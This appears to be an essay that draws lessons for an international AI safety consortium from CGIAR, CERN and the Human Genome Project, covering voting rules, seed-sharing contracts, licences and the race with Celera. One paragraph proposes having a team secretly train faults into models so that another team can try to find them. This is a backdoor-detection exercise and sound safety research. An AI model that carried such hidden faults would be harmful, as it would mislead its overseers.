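The reforms kept falling short partly because nobody had the legal power to merge or close a centre. Donors could only persuade a centre or cut its funding. They cut one centre's funding until it closed in 2004, and McCalla thinks the resulting bad feeling made later mergers harder. The merger of two livestock centres in Africa succeeded because scientists, donors and both boards came to support it, although that took four years. An AI consortium could avoid some of this by agreeing who may close or merge its laboratories at the start, before there are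 boards and buildings to protect.

### Did CGIAR lose its focus?

In 1972–75 CGIAR spent 74 percent of its budget on raising agricultural productivity. By 2004–05 the share was 34 percent, because CGIAR had taken on forests, water, fisheries, food policy and the environment.

The falling share exaggerates the change, because the whole budget grew. McCalla's totals for the nearest years are $63 million for 1976 and $450 million for 2006. At the two percentages, spending on productivity was about $47 million and then $153 million. American prices rose to about three and a half times their 1976 level over those 30 years, so this spending roughly kept up with inflation, while spending on everything else rose about fivefold in real terms. These rough figures suggest that CGIAR mostly added new work without shrinking the old, although some of the old work, including wheat breeding, did shrink.

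There were good reasons to widen the work. Higher yields had not ended rural poverty, and in some places farmers were using up their groundwater. Some of the later expansion also returned to the founders' original plan. The Ford and Rockefeller Foundations had set up the centres in Nigeria and Colombia partly to study how poor farmers combined crops, animals and soils, but donors excited by the new wheat and rice soon pushed both centres into ordinary crop breeding.

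CGIAR also expanded to raise money. In the late 1980s its chair proposed inviting ten existing institutes to join, because he expected governments to spend heavily on the environment and thought the institutes would bring their own funding. CGIAR took in five new centres, but little new money came, and they competed with the older centres for the available funds. Lynam and colleagues add that the move into natural resources made it harder to combine large-scale research with local needs. A plan for one river basin may be of little use in another, whereas a good wheat line can succeed in many countries.

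The wider aims were reasonable, but CGIAR never decided what to give up for them. An AI safety consortium could easily take on too many aims in the same way. Donors might ask it to work on jobs, school tutoring or the electricity use of data centres. All of these matter, and each request would probably come with some money.

### How the genome project's leaders decided

The Human Genome Project had no common legal body or governing board. About 20 laboratories in six countries took part, but five of them, four American and one British, produced most of the sequence. Their leaders settled practical matters in weekly telephone calls with Francis Collins, who ran the NIH's part of the project. Each of the three main funders controlled the grants to its own laboratories, so it could move money away from a slow laboratory without asking the others. In 1999 NIH concentrated its large-scale sequencing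 money on three university laboratories.

The project also had a measurable goal. The laboratories divided the genome into regions, aimed for no more than one error in 10,000 letters, and checked samples of one another's work. When the project ended in 2003, its leaders reported that they had covered 99 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome at that accuracy. Participants had argued over methods, such as whether to produce a rough draft first, but such disputes are easier to settle than disputes over which goal to pursue.

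In 1971, CGIAR had four centres, eleven donors and a shared wish for bigger harvests. By 2006 it had 64 members and many aims. Informal agreement works well in a small group that wants one thing, which is a reason for an AI consortium to start small. But a small group of laboratories and funders can ignore everyone else. That would matter more for an AI model than it did for a DNA sequence, which was the same whoever produced it, because a model's makers choose what it will refuse to do and whose instructions it follows first.

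### Members, votes and computers

Forethought's plan for an international AI project would distribute votes according to investment. The United States would own 52 percent of the shares, and the eight other founding countries would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that kept to the project's limits on training, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Companies could invest but not vote. A simple majority would settle ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone.

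Major decisions would include which company builds the models, what principles the models must follow and when to release them. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition is crucial because, if only the founders' shares carried votes, the United States would hold 52 out of 67, or 78 percent, and could meet the first condition alone. To meet the second, it would need five of the other eight founders to reach six out of nine. But the draft treaty attached to the plan requires only two-thirds of the votes. That may be an oversight, but under that wording the United States could perhaps decide everything by itself.

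The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint for a European "CERN for AI" would spread power more widely. Each member country would nominate one political representative to the board, subject to the other members' approval. Votes would be weighted partly by investment. Major decisions would need a large majority of the weighted votes, and strategic ones, such as rules for admitting new members, would also need a large majority of the founders. The blueprint leaves the exact thresholds to negotiation. The board could suspend a member's votes or expel it for passing on restricted technology.

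The two plans also differ from CGIAR's first design, which kept governments at a distance from the research. The European blueprint argues that AI has become so political that governments would influence a board of scientists behind the scenes, so it is better to have them on the board openly. The board would choose the executive director and approve the riskiest releases, and two expert boards would advise it. The staff would make daily decisions.

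CERN changed its voting rules as its membership grew. Its former director-general Christopher Llewellyn Smith writes in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) that most matters formally need the support of two-thirds of the member states. In the early decades, small contributors had an understanding that they wouldn't outvote large ones on money. CERN later made this a rule. From 1991, its finance committee's recommendations also needed the support of countries paying 55 percent of the budget, a share later raised to 70 percent. In practice, delegates usually negotiate until they agree, often over dinner. CGIAR's council has a similar test that counts both members and contributions, but uses it only when consensus fails.

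| | Who votes | Usual decisions | Largest decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGIAR council | Up to 15 funders and 5 developing countries | Consensus, or two-thirds of members present and of contributions | The same |
| CERN | Member states | Two-thirds, though usually consensus | Unanimity for new members and major projects |
| Forethought | Countries, by investment | Simple majority | Two-thirds of votes and of founders |
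| Centre for Future Generations | Full member countries, partly by investment | Not specified | Large weighted majority, sometimes of founders too |

Votes matter less if one country can seize the computers. Forethought proposes putting half of the project's data centres in the United States, to win American support and because electricity is generally cheaper there, and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut the data centres down, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt a model. Forethought doesn't say whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, a country with perhaps 2 percent of the shares could halt the whole project. If several leaders had to agree, the United States might take over its half of the computers before they did.

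The host also gains money and influence. Four governments offered to host CERN in 1952, and Geneva won because it was central and Switzerland had been neutral in the war. Llewellyn Smith thinks political and economic considerations usually outweigh technical ones in such choices. Because staff spend their salaries locally, some international organisations charge the host extra, and the European blueprint suggests that host countries could pay for their own infrastructure. A stable host matters too. When civil war drove CGIAR's West African rice centre out of Côte d'Ivoire in the early 2000s, it moved in with another centre in Benin, but a large data centre would be much harder to move.

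### Could the United States and China both belong?

Rival countries have shared research bodies before. The United States and China both belong to ITER, the fusion experiment, and a Chinese laboratory sequenced about one percent of the human genome for the public project. SESAME, a research centre in Jordan that produces intense X-rays, counts Iran and Israel among its members. All of SESAME's members already belonged to UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, and Llewellyn Smith thinks it helped that UNESCO called the founding meeting. But these bodies produce knowledge with little immediate military use, and even CERN decided to end its cooperation with Russia when their agreement expired in 2024.

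Neither AI plan gives the United States and China equal standing. Forethought invites China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would not agree to that. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, although Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. China could buy at most 23 percent of the shares, too little to block a major decision, and would need an American-led project's permission to train its largest models. China has little reason to accept, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The European blueprint would restrict full membership to trusted allies and might require members to respect democracy and human rights, which would probably exclude China. It does not include the United States among its proposed founders.

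The US-led partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would seek agreements with adversaries only as its last step. That order makes the first stage easier, but China might see the partnership as an attempt to dominate it, and might speed up its own AI work before any talks began.

A body that only developed safety tests would have a better chance of including both. Each country could run the tests on its own models and keep the models at home, much as national programmes tested CIMMYT's wheat in their own fields. They would still have to decide which results to share, and neither would want to reveal how well its models could carry out a cyberattack. American membership would also be uncertain from year to year, because US contributions to international bodies without a treaty normally depend on annual funding.

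### How would a board know that AI is safe?

Forethought's draft treaty defines a model as safe if its developers have tested it extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and if it cannot help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan, such as making a new biological weapon. The first condition requires effort from developers but sets no acceptable level of risk. The second is clear, but testing cannot prove that a model meets it, because nobody can try every way of asking a model for help.

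Passing every test doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar cases. If people use it a million times a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests, and attackers will look for cases that don't. The Human Genome Project could tolerate an error rate that allowed about 300,000 wrong letters in three billion because a wrong letter in a database rarely hurts anyone, whereas a model that helps even one person with a weapon could cause a disaster.

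A board could still measure parts of the problem. It could have one team secretly train faults into 100 models and count how many of those faults another team found. If the second team found 60 one year and 80 the next, its methods would probably have improved, though perhaps only at finding the kinds of fault the first team thought of. The board could also count serious incidents and check how many developers used the consortium's methods. It would need several measures, because staff who had to meet a single target would learn to meet it whether or not AI became safer.

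The European blueprint takes a more practical approach. It would set thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance and specify what must happen when a model crosses one. If a model became skilled enough at synthetic biology, for example, the institution might have to monitor its use more closely or guard it better against theft. A second plan would specify when the institution's own rules must change, so that members wouldn't have to negotiate the changes in an emergency. A board can check whether staff followed rules like these, but it can't be sure that the thresholds are set at the right level.

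Someone independent should check researchers' work, since researchers have an interest in reporting success. CGIAR's council, rather than its management, approves the budget of its evaluation service. The European blueprint would have one of its expert boards audit the institution and publish part of its findings without interference from management. But that board's members would also propose their own successors, so over time they might favor people who think much as they do.

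## Rules that keep results shared, and evidence on what sharing is worth

For its first two decades, CGIAR shared seed mostly on trust. Its centres sent breeding lines to whoever asked, and few people worried about who owned them. By the early 1990s, companies were patenting plants and governments were claiming the crop diversity inside their borders, so CGIAR had to put its sharing terms into contracts. The Human Genome Project wrote down its sharing rule in 1996, before it had sequenced much human DNA. Celera then charged for access to part of the same genome, and an economist later used the contrast to estimate the value of open access.

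### From common heritage to private and national property

In 1983 member countries of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a non-binding agreement that treated crop genetic resources as the "heritage of mankind". The agreement matched what the centres already did. In the mid-1990s CIMMYT's genebank was still sending out about 7,000 wheat samples a year, some of them to companies.

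Meanwhile, companies gained two kinds of rights over plants. Plant variety rights, which several European countries agreed on in 1961, give a breeder control over sales of a new variety but let other breeders cross it with their own, which is known as the breeders' exemption. A patent usually has no such exemption, so its owner can stop others from breeding with a plant or using a gene or laboratory method. The United States began to allow ordinary patents on plants in the 1980s, and private breeding grew quickly. Byerlee and Dubin report that by 1994 two-thirds of American plant breeders worked for companies.

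In April 1994 governments signed TRIPS, an intellectual property agreement that applies to every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It required developing countries as well as rich ones to give breeders some form of legal protection for new plant varieties.

Many developing countries thought it was unfair that seed collected from their farmers was treated as everyone's heritage, while the varieties that companies bred from it were private property. Critics called this "biopiracy". The Convention on Biological Diversity, which took effect in December 1993, replaced the idea of common heritage with national sovereignty, so each country could decide who took genetic material from its territory and on what terms. Peru and India used it to restrict exports of crop material, and there were signs that genebanks were sending out less seed. Developing countries had much to lose if less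 seed was shared, since most of the seed exchanged for food and farming went to them or moved between them.

National control also works poorly for crop breeding. Modern wheat descends from many traditional varieties from around the world. If each country of origin could set its own terms, a breeder might need dozens of agreements before making a single cross.

Patents cause a similar problem in the laboratory. Golden Rice is rice engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its developers wanted poor farmers to have it, but making it involved up to 71 patents held by 31 organisations. If each organisation independently had a 95 percent chance of agreeing to a licence, the chance that all 31 would agree would be 0.95<sup>31</sup>, or about 20 percent. Even when every owner is willing, somebody has to find them all, pay lawyers and settle the terms.

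The developers did get licences, which covered farmers in developing countries who earned less than $10,000 a year. The figure of 71 also overstates the obstacle in many places, because a patent applies only in the country that grants it and companies seldom take out patents in small, poor countries. Scientists there can often use a patented gene without permission if they can get the seed, although exporting the crop to a country where the gene is patented could cause trouble. Byerlee and Dubin see more difficulty for large developing countries such as Brazil, China and India, where patents are more common.

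### One contract for seed

Governments negotiated over these conflicting claims for seven years and in 2001 adopted the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which took effect in 2004. Under the treaty, countries keep their sovereignty but place seed of listed crops in a common pool. The list covers 35 crops and 29 forage plants but leaves out some important crops, such as soybean and groundnut.

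Anyone who takes seed from the pool accepts the same standard contract. Recipients may not claim intellectual property rights over the seed they receive, but they can protect varieties they breed from it. CGIAR's centres have used the contract since January 2007, and they also use it for crops not on the list.

The contract is meant to return some money to the countries and farmers who maintain crop diversity. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *11th Session of the ITPGRFA Governing Body* (2025) describes two ways to pay. A company that sells a variety bred from the pool, and restricts others from using it for research and breeding, owes 0.77 percent of its sales of that variety. It can instead pay 0.5 percent of all its sales of that crop, including varieties not bred from the pool.

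Suppose a company sells $100 million of wheat seed a year, including $10 million of a patented variety bred from the pool. The first option costs $77,000 and the second $500,000. The second becomes cheaper only if restricted varieties make up more than about 65 percent of the company's wheat sales. A company can also avoid the compulsory payment by choosing plant variety rights over a patent, because those rights still let other breeders use the variety. This gives companies a reason to keep new varieties open to breeders, but the fund may get nothing from a successful product.

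The contract has worked well as a way of moving seed. From January 2007 to August 2025, CGIAR centres sent out nearly 6.1 million samples under more than 64,000 contracts. Four-fifths went to developing countries and to countries moving from planned to market economies. CIMMYT alone accounted for more than half. Nnadozie, the treaty's secretary, argues that standard terms cut costs and build trust because people don't have to negotiate each exchange. He is defending his own organisation's work, but negotiating 64,000 contracts separately would probably have been impractical.

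Recipients in countries that have not joined the treaty can also use the pool. By August 2025, they had signed 10,449 contracts, about 9 percent of the total, according to FAO. These countries can benefit without adding their own seed to the pool. The treaty's designers accepted some free riding in return for a system that breeders almost everywhere could use.

The contract has raised very little money. European governments said in 2025 that only 2 percent of contributions to the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund came from compulsory payments by users. Companies made no voluntary contributions in 2024–25. If total contributions were about the size of the fund's latest round of projects, $11 million, compulsory payments would have come to roughly $220,000.

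### Twelve years of talks without agreement

In 2013 the treaty's members began negotiating changes to bring in more money. The talks collapsed in 2019 and resumed in 2022. Members met in Lima in November 2025 and again failed to agree.

Countries disagreed about how users should pay and how much. Most developing countries wanted every user to take out a subscription, which would provide a steadier income than payments that start only when a particular variety reaches the market, years later. Many rich countries wanted to keep the option to pay only for particular material. The rates that regions proposed differed in some cases by a factor of ten.

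Rich countries also wanted to add more crops to the pool, arguing that a larger pool would attract more paying users. Developing countries were reluctant to contribute more seed because they had received so little money from the crops already in the pool.

The hardest question was whether to require payment for using genetic sequence data. A company can now find a useful gene in a seed's sequence data and recreate it without receiving the seed, and so without signing the contract. Developing countries wanted compulsory payments for using the data. Some rich countries said the treaty didn't cover the data and that any payment should be voluntary.

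On the last evening, the chair, Alwin Kopše of Switzerland, proposed adopting a revised contract and leaving the payment rates to the next session. Many developing countries objected that they had received a complicated legal text late and only in English, after days of closed meetings. The members decide by consensus, so they could only record the proposal, and the existing contract remains in force.

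An AI consortium would face a problem like the one with sequence data. If its licence covered only a model's weights, a company could use distillation to copy much of what the model had learned and owe nothing. The treaty talks and CGIAR's failed mergers are both reasons to decide, before anyone joins, how the rules can be changed.

### How CGIAR's centres use patents themselves

CGIAR's experts disagreed about how to respond to patents. *When Public Goods Go Private* (2024) divides them into "maximalists", who thought owning patents would help the centres get their technology to farmers, "rejectionists", who considered ownership contrary to CGIAR's purpose, and "adaptationists", who disliked the trend towards patenting but wanted to adjust to it. The adaptationists largely won, and CGIAR's rules allow a centre to seek a patent when this would help technology reach poor farmers or stop somebody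 else from patenting the same thing first. A centre can also let a company use its patents in exchange for the use of the company's.

The centres have used this freedom sparingly. From 2012 to 2021 they filed 52 patent applications, some of them repeat filings for the same invention, and seven applications for plant variety rights. IRRI made most of these. By 2022 patent offices had granted only three of the patents. Patents have not earned the centres much money, as had been hoped, or taken over their research, as had been feared.

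Exclusive deals have become much more common. Over the same ten years the centres signed 302 agreements that gave someone, nearly always a company, limited exclusive use of a CGIAR technology. They signed 273 of these after the start of 2017, and most of those were between CIMMYT and seed companies. Such deals can bring a public variety to more farmers. A small seed company has to multiply a new maize variety, advertise it and persuade shops to stock it, and it may not bother if a competitor can sell the same seed the next year. But exclusivity also leaves farmers with only one supplier for that variety.

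A consortium might need similar deals to adapt a model for hospitals in a small country, where one company would have to pay for translation, testing and support. The consortium could limit the company's exclusive right to that country and to a few years, and keep the original model available to everyone else.

### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda at the Wellcome Trust's invitation. John Sulston of the Sanger Centre and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St Louis persuaded the others that laboratories should put new human DNA sequence in public databases every day. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to research on the worm *C. elegans*. Sulston and Waterston had worked on it, and worm researchers had long shared their genetic maps before publishing them.

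Until then, the American rule had given laboratories six months to release their data. Daily release was more useful because many laboratories were working on the same genome, and each could see which regions the others had covered and check their work for errors. Journal articles would have come far too late for this.

Daily release also made patenting harder. A laboratory with six months to study its data could look for valuable genes and file patent applications before anyone else saw the data. In 24 hours it could do very little of either, and once a sequence was public, nobody could easily claim it as a new invention. The fixed deadline also left less room for argument, because no laboratory could say that its data weren't ready.

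The principles began as an agreement among scientists, which the funders then enforced. NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for 90 percent of the project's human sequencing, so a laboratory that held back data could expect this to count against its next grant application. By early 1998, the funders had written daily release into formal policies. Germany, Japan and France had or were planning rules that conflicted with daily release, and had to make exceptions so that their scientists could stay in the project.

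Practice was looser than the 24-hour rule suggests. Maxson Jones and colleagues describe the principles as "aspirational and flexible in implementation", and write only that laboratories "presumably" posted their data on time. Scientists also worried that someone else would download their data and publish the first analysis. Between 1998 and 2003 the project revised its guidance several times to protect credit for those who had done the sequencing.

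The principles bound the laboratories but put no conditions on users. A company could download a gene's sequence, discover what the gene did and patent a test based on it. Celera could combine the public data with its own. *The science commons in health research* (Cook-Deegan, 2006) cites a count of more than 4,000 human DNA sequences that were subject to claims in US patents. The project had put its data in the public domain, where anyone may use them for any purpose. It could instead have tried "copyleft", a kind of licence that lets people use something only if they don't restrict later users.

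Placing no conditions on users helped win support from industry. As Cook-Deegan explains, some established drug companies paid for open genetic data because they didn't want start-ups to own data the drug companies needed for research. Merck, for example, funded a public collection of gene fragments in the mid-1990s. Companies that build products on AI models might likewise support a public model because it would make them less dependent on the few firms that sell access to the best models.

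### What Celera's restrictions cost research

Celera published a draft of the genome in 2001 but kept control of its data through contracts. Anyone could view the data for free, and academics could use them for non-commercial research, but nobody could pass them on. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to develop a product from the data had to negotiate a further licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public laboratories sequenced it too, and by 2003 they had sequenced all of Celera's genes.

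Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, used this episode to test whether restricting access slowed later research. Celera had been the first to sequence 1,682 of the 27,882 known human genes, about 6 percent, and controlled the data on them for up to two years. Williams compared these with 2,851 genes that became public in 2001. She counted scientific papers about each gene, checked whether researchers had linked it to a disease or other trait, and looked for it in a directory of genetic tests.

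| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of publications, 2001–09 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a disease or trait | 40% | 56% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These differences don't prove that the restrictions did harm. Some public laboratories had targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left for Celera may have been less interesting. Scientists had published less about Celera's genes even before 2001. When Williams took those earlier publications into account, the gap in later publications shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 publications per gene.

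She therefore made two further checks. In one, she followed each gene over time to see what changed when Celera's control ended. This removes any lasting difference between Celera's genes and the others, such as how scientifically interesting they were. She also allowed for changes that affected all genes in a given year, such as a rise in research funding. Celera's control was associated with 0.11 fewer publications per gene each year, compared with an average of 0.24 for all genes. It also lowered the chance of a known link to a disease or trait by about 8 percentage points. Publications rose in the first year of open access and stayed higher, so scientists had not simply been delaying papers until the restrictions ended.

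The other check used only Celera's genes. The public laboratories sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes they sequenced first, so the timing was close to random. Research on each group increased in the year it became public. The two groups soon had similar numbers of papers per year, but several years later the genes released in 2003 still had fewer known links to diseases or traits. These results are consistent with scientists losing a year of research to the extra year of restricted access and never making it up. The evidence for this lasting gap is moderate, because the gap was statistically clear in only some years.

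Williams summarised the loss as 20 to 30 percent of later research and product development, but her individual estimates vary more. After she allowed for earlier publications, the loss was about 15 percent for papers, 23 percent for diagnostic tests and 35 percent for tentative links. She also calculated that Celera's genes would have had about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests if they had matched the others. Both figures come from the simple comparison in the table, so they are probably too high.

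This effect is puzzling because the contracts would soon lapse and Celera would have gained by licensing any promising product. Williams suggests several reasons. A company that developed a test before agreeing terms would be in a weak bargaining position, because it had already spent the money. If it approached Celera first, it would have to reveal its idea to a firm that might copy it. Academics could use the data but were not always sure what the contract allowed. One scientist told Williams that she didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

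Williams could not tell how much research disappeared and how much moved to other genes. If scientists who avoided a Celera gene did equally good work on another, the loss to science as a whole was smaller than her estimates.

Williams also did not try to judge whether Celera left the world better off. The company controlled 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, a total of some 2,300 gene-years. If its challenge led the public project to release all 27,882 genes just one month earlier, the gain would roughly offset this loss, counting every gene equally. Williams found that the world would have learned more if somebody had paid Celera to make its data public in 2001. An AI consortium could do the same by buying a useful safety tool or dataset from a company and releasing it.

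### Why gene patents seemed to do less harm

By contrast, a later study by Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on later research or product development. Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful US patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. Here, too, a simple comparison would mislead, because companies tended to patent the more valuable genes. The study therefore used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others. Whether an application goes to a strict or a lenient examiner has little to do with the gene's value, so the assignment works rather like a lottery.

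Both results can be right, because Celera's contracts and gene patents restricted different things. A patent application makes the sequence public, so any scientist can read it and start work. Many academic researchers ignore patents, and owners rarely sue them. Celera's contracts applied to the data, so a scientist had to accept the company's terms before seeing them.

The 2019 study also compared patent applications that succeeded with applications that failed. An application can take years, and nobody knows the outcome in the meantime. If that uncertainty discouraged researchers, it would have done so in both groups, and the comparison could not detect it. An average can also obscure important exceptions. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop other American laboratories from selling tests, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that naturally occurring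 DNA cannot be patented.

This suggests that an AI consortium should worry more about access to models and data than about patents on published methods. Safety researchers can usually at least experiment with a patented technique they have read about. But researchers who can use a model only under a company's terms are more like Celera's academic users, and may avoid some work because the terms are unclear.

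Agres reports in *Dueling Databases* that Celera closed its data subscription service in 2005 and gave its human, mouse and rat data to GenBank, the public American database. Collins, the public project's leader, said it would be surprising if another company tried to make a business of selling such basic data. But Celera had already earned hundreds of millions of dollars from subscribers, who knew the human sequence would soon be free and paid to have it earlier. AI companies also sell a head start over free alternatives, but unlike Celera, which could sequence the human genome only once, they can renew it with each new model.

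### What a licence for a shared AI model can require

A consortium that publishes a model's weights also has to decide what users may do with them. Under a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, people can use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the legal notices. Switzerland released Apertus under Apache 2.0. Other developers add conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, and barred everyone from using the model's answers to improve most other language models. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 on terms that required very large commercial users to display the model's name.

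It is uncertain whether courts would enforce such conditions. Copyright normally protects human authorship, but an automatic procedure sets a model's weights. If copyright doesn't cover them, the licence may bind only people who have agreed to it, not someone who gets a copy from one of them. The seed treaty partly addresses this problem by requiring recipients who pass seed on to do so under the same contract, and by allowing FAO to take action on behalf of the common pool if someone breaks the terms. An AI consortium would need a similar body with the legal right and the money to enforce its licence.

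Even a valid licence is hard to police. A company can change a model, run it on its own computers and show customers only the answers. Outsiders can sometimes recognise the original model from those answers, but much less reliably than a DNA test can identify a seed variety. A consortium also cannot take a model back after people have downloaded it, so a licence gives little protection against determined misuse.

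Under a permissive licence, firms could build closed products on a consortium's work, as seed companies did on CIMMYT's. Private breeders produced about 20 percent of the wheat varieties released in developing countries between 1988 and 2002, and Byerlee and Dubin report that 50 to 80 percent of those had CIMMYT parents. The original lines remained free to everyone else. Farmers gained more varieties to choose from, and the breeders' exemption kept most of those varieties open to other breeders.

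AI has no general equivalent of that exemption. A company that improves a public model can keep the new weights secret and forbid customers to train other models on the improved model's answers. The consortium would then help its competitors without learning anything from them. This matters less for a free safety test, which is still useful inside a closed product. It is much more serious if the consortium is trying to maintain a leading model and loses every improvement.

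A copyleft licence would require users to share their improvements. Software developers have used such licences successfully for decades, most famously for Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Many companies contribute to Linux because keeping a private version up to date is more work than sharing their changes. But the Linux licence requires people to publish their changes only when they distribute the software. Most AI companies would never distribute a modified model, because customers use it over the internet. A consortium's licence would have to cover online services too, as some software licences do.

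It would also have to define what counts as an improvement, since a company might adjust the weights, combine two models, or use one model's answers to train another. Plant breeders have argued for years about the similar question of when a variety is "essentially derived" from an earlier one. Some improvements should stay private. A hospital that trained a model on patients' records could not safely publish the result, because models sometimes repeat what they were trained on.

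A duty to share would probably deter many commercial users. Suppose a company would save $2 million by starting from the consortium's model instead of the next best free one, but would lose $5 million in sales by publishing its improvements. It would choose the other model. The consortium can therefore impose only sharing terms that cost users less than they save by choosing its model over free alternatives. Strong open-weight models are already free, so those savings may be small or negative.

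The International HapMap Project, which began in 2002 to map common differences in human DNA, at first made users promise not to restrict other people's access to its data. The promise was meant to stop people from using the data to patent genetic patterns before the map was finished, but it also kept the data out of public databases that placed no conditions on their users. The project dropped the requirement in 2004.

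Copyleft works better when the shared good is hard to replace. Byerlee and Dubin describe the Public Intellectual Property Resource for Agriculture, a group of mostly American public research bodies. It licenses technology for humanitarian use in developing countries on condition that users license whatever they derive from it on the same terms. A consortium with a unique set of safety data could set a similar condition. It could also copy the seed treaty and let companies choose between keeping their improvements open and paying a small share of sales. The treaty's income has been small, which suggests that the consortium shouldn't rely on these payments.

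A narrower duty would put off fewer users. The consortium could let companies keep their commercial improvements but ask them to report serious safety faults they find in the shared model. It could reward companies that report faults by warning them early about faults others find, giving them time to fix their products before the details become public. The warning would be a club good for a few weeks, after which the repaired model would be free to everyone.

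## The race between the public genome project and Celera, and racing in AI

Until 1998 the Human Genome Project had no serious competitor, and its leaders planned to finish in 2005. After Celera appeared, they published a rough draft and then finished two years ahead of that plan. Competition sped up the project, but its other effects also matter here because an AI consortium would be joining a race that has already begun.

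### Two ways to sequence a genome

No machine in the 1990s could read a chromosome from end to end. Laboratories broke DNA into fragments, read roughly 500 letters at a time, and used a computer to join the reads wherever the end of one matched the start of another. The public project and Celera both used this "shotgun" technique. Human DNA contains many passages that recur almost unchanged elsewhere, so the computer can easily join two reads that belong far apart.

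The public laboratories dealt with this by making a map first. They copied the genome in pieces of about 170,000 letters, worked out where each piece belonged, then shredded and reassembled the pieces one at a time. In WHYY's *25 years later* (2025), Francis Collins compares this to shredding *War and Peace* one page at a time. Celera planned to shred the whole genome at once. This would save the time needed to make the map, but each read could then come from anywhere in the genome's three billion letters.

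To avoid wrong joins, Celera read both ends of fragments of known approximate length, from 2,000 to 50,000 letters. If one end lay just before a repeated passage and the other just after it, Celera could work out how the two sides fitted together without assembling the repeat.

Both methods require reading the genome several times. If reads fall at random and cover it *c* times on average, they miss a fraction of about e<sup>−c</sup> of the letters. Twofold coverage misses about 14 percent, and fivefold coverage misses about 0.7 percent, or some 20 million letters scattered across many small gaps. Closing the gaps and correcting mistakes takes slower, targeted work called finishing.

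### From Celera's announcement to the finished sequence

In May 1998 Venter told a meeting of the project's leading scientists that he was starting a company to sequence the human genome. He had $300 million from Perkin-Elmer, which made sequencing machines, and planned to finish by 2001. Lauren Linton, who led the sequencing centre at the Whitehead Institute, told WHYY that Venter suggested the project sequence the mouse instead. The project's leaders feared that Congress would stop funding the project because a company had promised to finish four years sooner.

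That September the public project moved its own target from 2005 to 2003. Celera would still have finished first, so in February 1999 the five largest public laboratories met in Houston to discuss publishing a rough draft by spring 2000. Sulston (2002) recalls in *The Common Thread* that Robert Waterston doubted they could do it. They had finished about 15 percent of the genome and could expect to finish about half by the end of 2000 under their existing plan. Sulston argued for the draft because biologists could use even rough sequence, and because nobody could patent the sequence itself once it was public. By the end of the day Sulston was at the blackboard dividing up the chromosomes.

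His own laboratory, the Sanger Centre, had to triple its output in less than a year. All the large laboratories wanted the new machines that Celera was installing, and Perkin-Elmer sold them to both sides for $300,000 each. The Whitehead Institute ordered 125. Tony White, Perkin-Elmer's chief executive, later said of Celera's launch that "we set off an arms race". Today's AI chipmakers are in a similar position to Perkin-Elmer, since they profit from a race whoever wins it.

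Late in 1999 the two sides discussed combining their data. At a meeting on 29 December, Celera demanded that no other company be allowed to sell the combined data for three to five years. Collins would accept a year at most. The talks failed, and in March 2000 the Wellcome Trust gave the press a confidential letter that set out the public side's version of events.

About a week later, on 14 March, Bill Clinton and Tony Blair declared that all researchers should have free access to the human genome sequence. Their statement changed no law and explicitly supported intellectual property, but an American radio network reported that they had agreed to ban patents on genes. The Nasdaq index fell by more than 200 points, and ten biotechnology companies lost $30 billion of their value in a day. The index recovered almost immediately, though Celera's shares stayed well below their peak.

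Clinton told his science adviser to make the two groups work together. An official at the Department of Energy invited Collins and Venter to his house for beer and pizza, and after several evenings they agreed to announce their drafts jointly. They did so on 26 June 2000, a day when Clinton and Blair were both free. Sulston writes that "we were just a bunch of phonies" and admits that neither side was really ready.

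The two groups published their papers in February 2001, the public project in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*. The public draft contained about 90 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome, in some 150,000 separate stretches. Only the public laboratories finished the sequence. They announced its completion in April 2003, and the version they released that October had 512 stretches.

### Did Celera need the public data?

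Celera had planned to cover the genome ten times over with its own reads. In January 2000 it said it would stop at about four and use the public data as well. It also announced that it had 81 percent of the genome, or 90 percent with the public data included. The public project had already sequenced about half the genome, but to many people the announcement sounded as if Celera had done nine times as much work. The public data added only 9 percentage points because they mostly covered regions that Celera had also sampled, though much less thoroughly.

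The scientific dispute began in March 2002, when Waterston, Lander and Sulston, who had all led public laboratories, published *On the sequencing of the human genome* in the journal PNAS. They pointed out that Celera had never tried to assemble its own data alone for its 2001 paper. It had cut the public sequence into 550-letter pieces, each overlapping the next by half, and mixed them with its own reads. They argued that such evenly spaced pieces would join up again, so Celera had indirectly used the public project's assembly.

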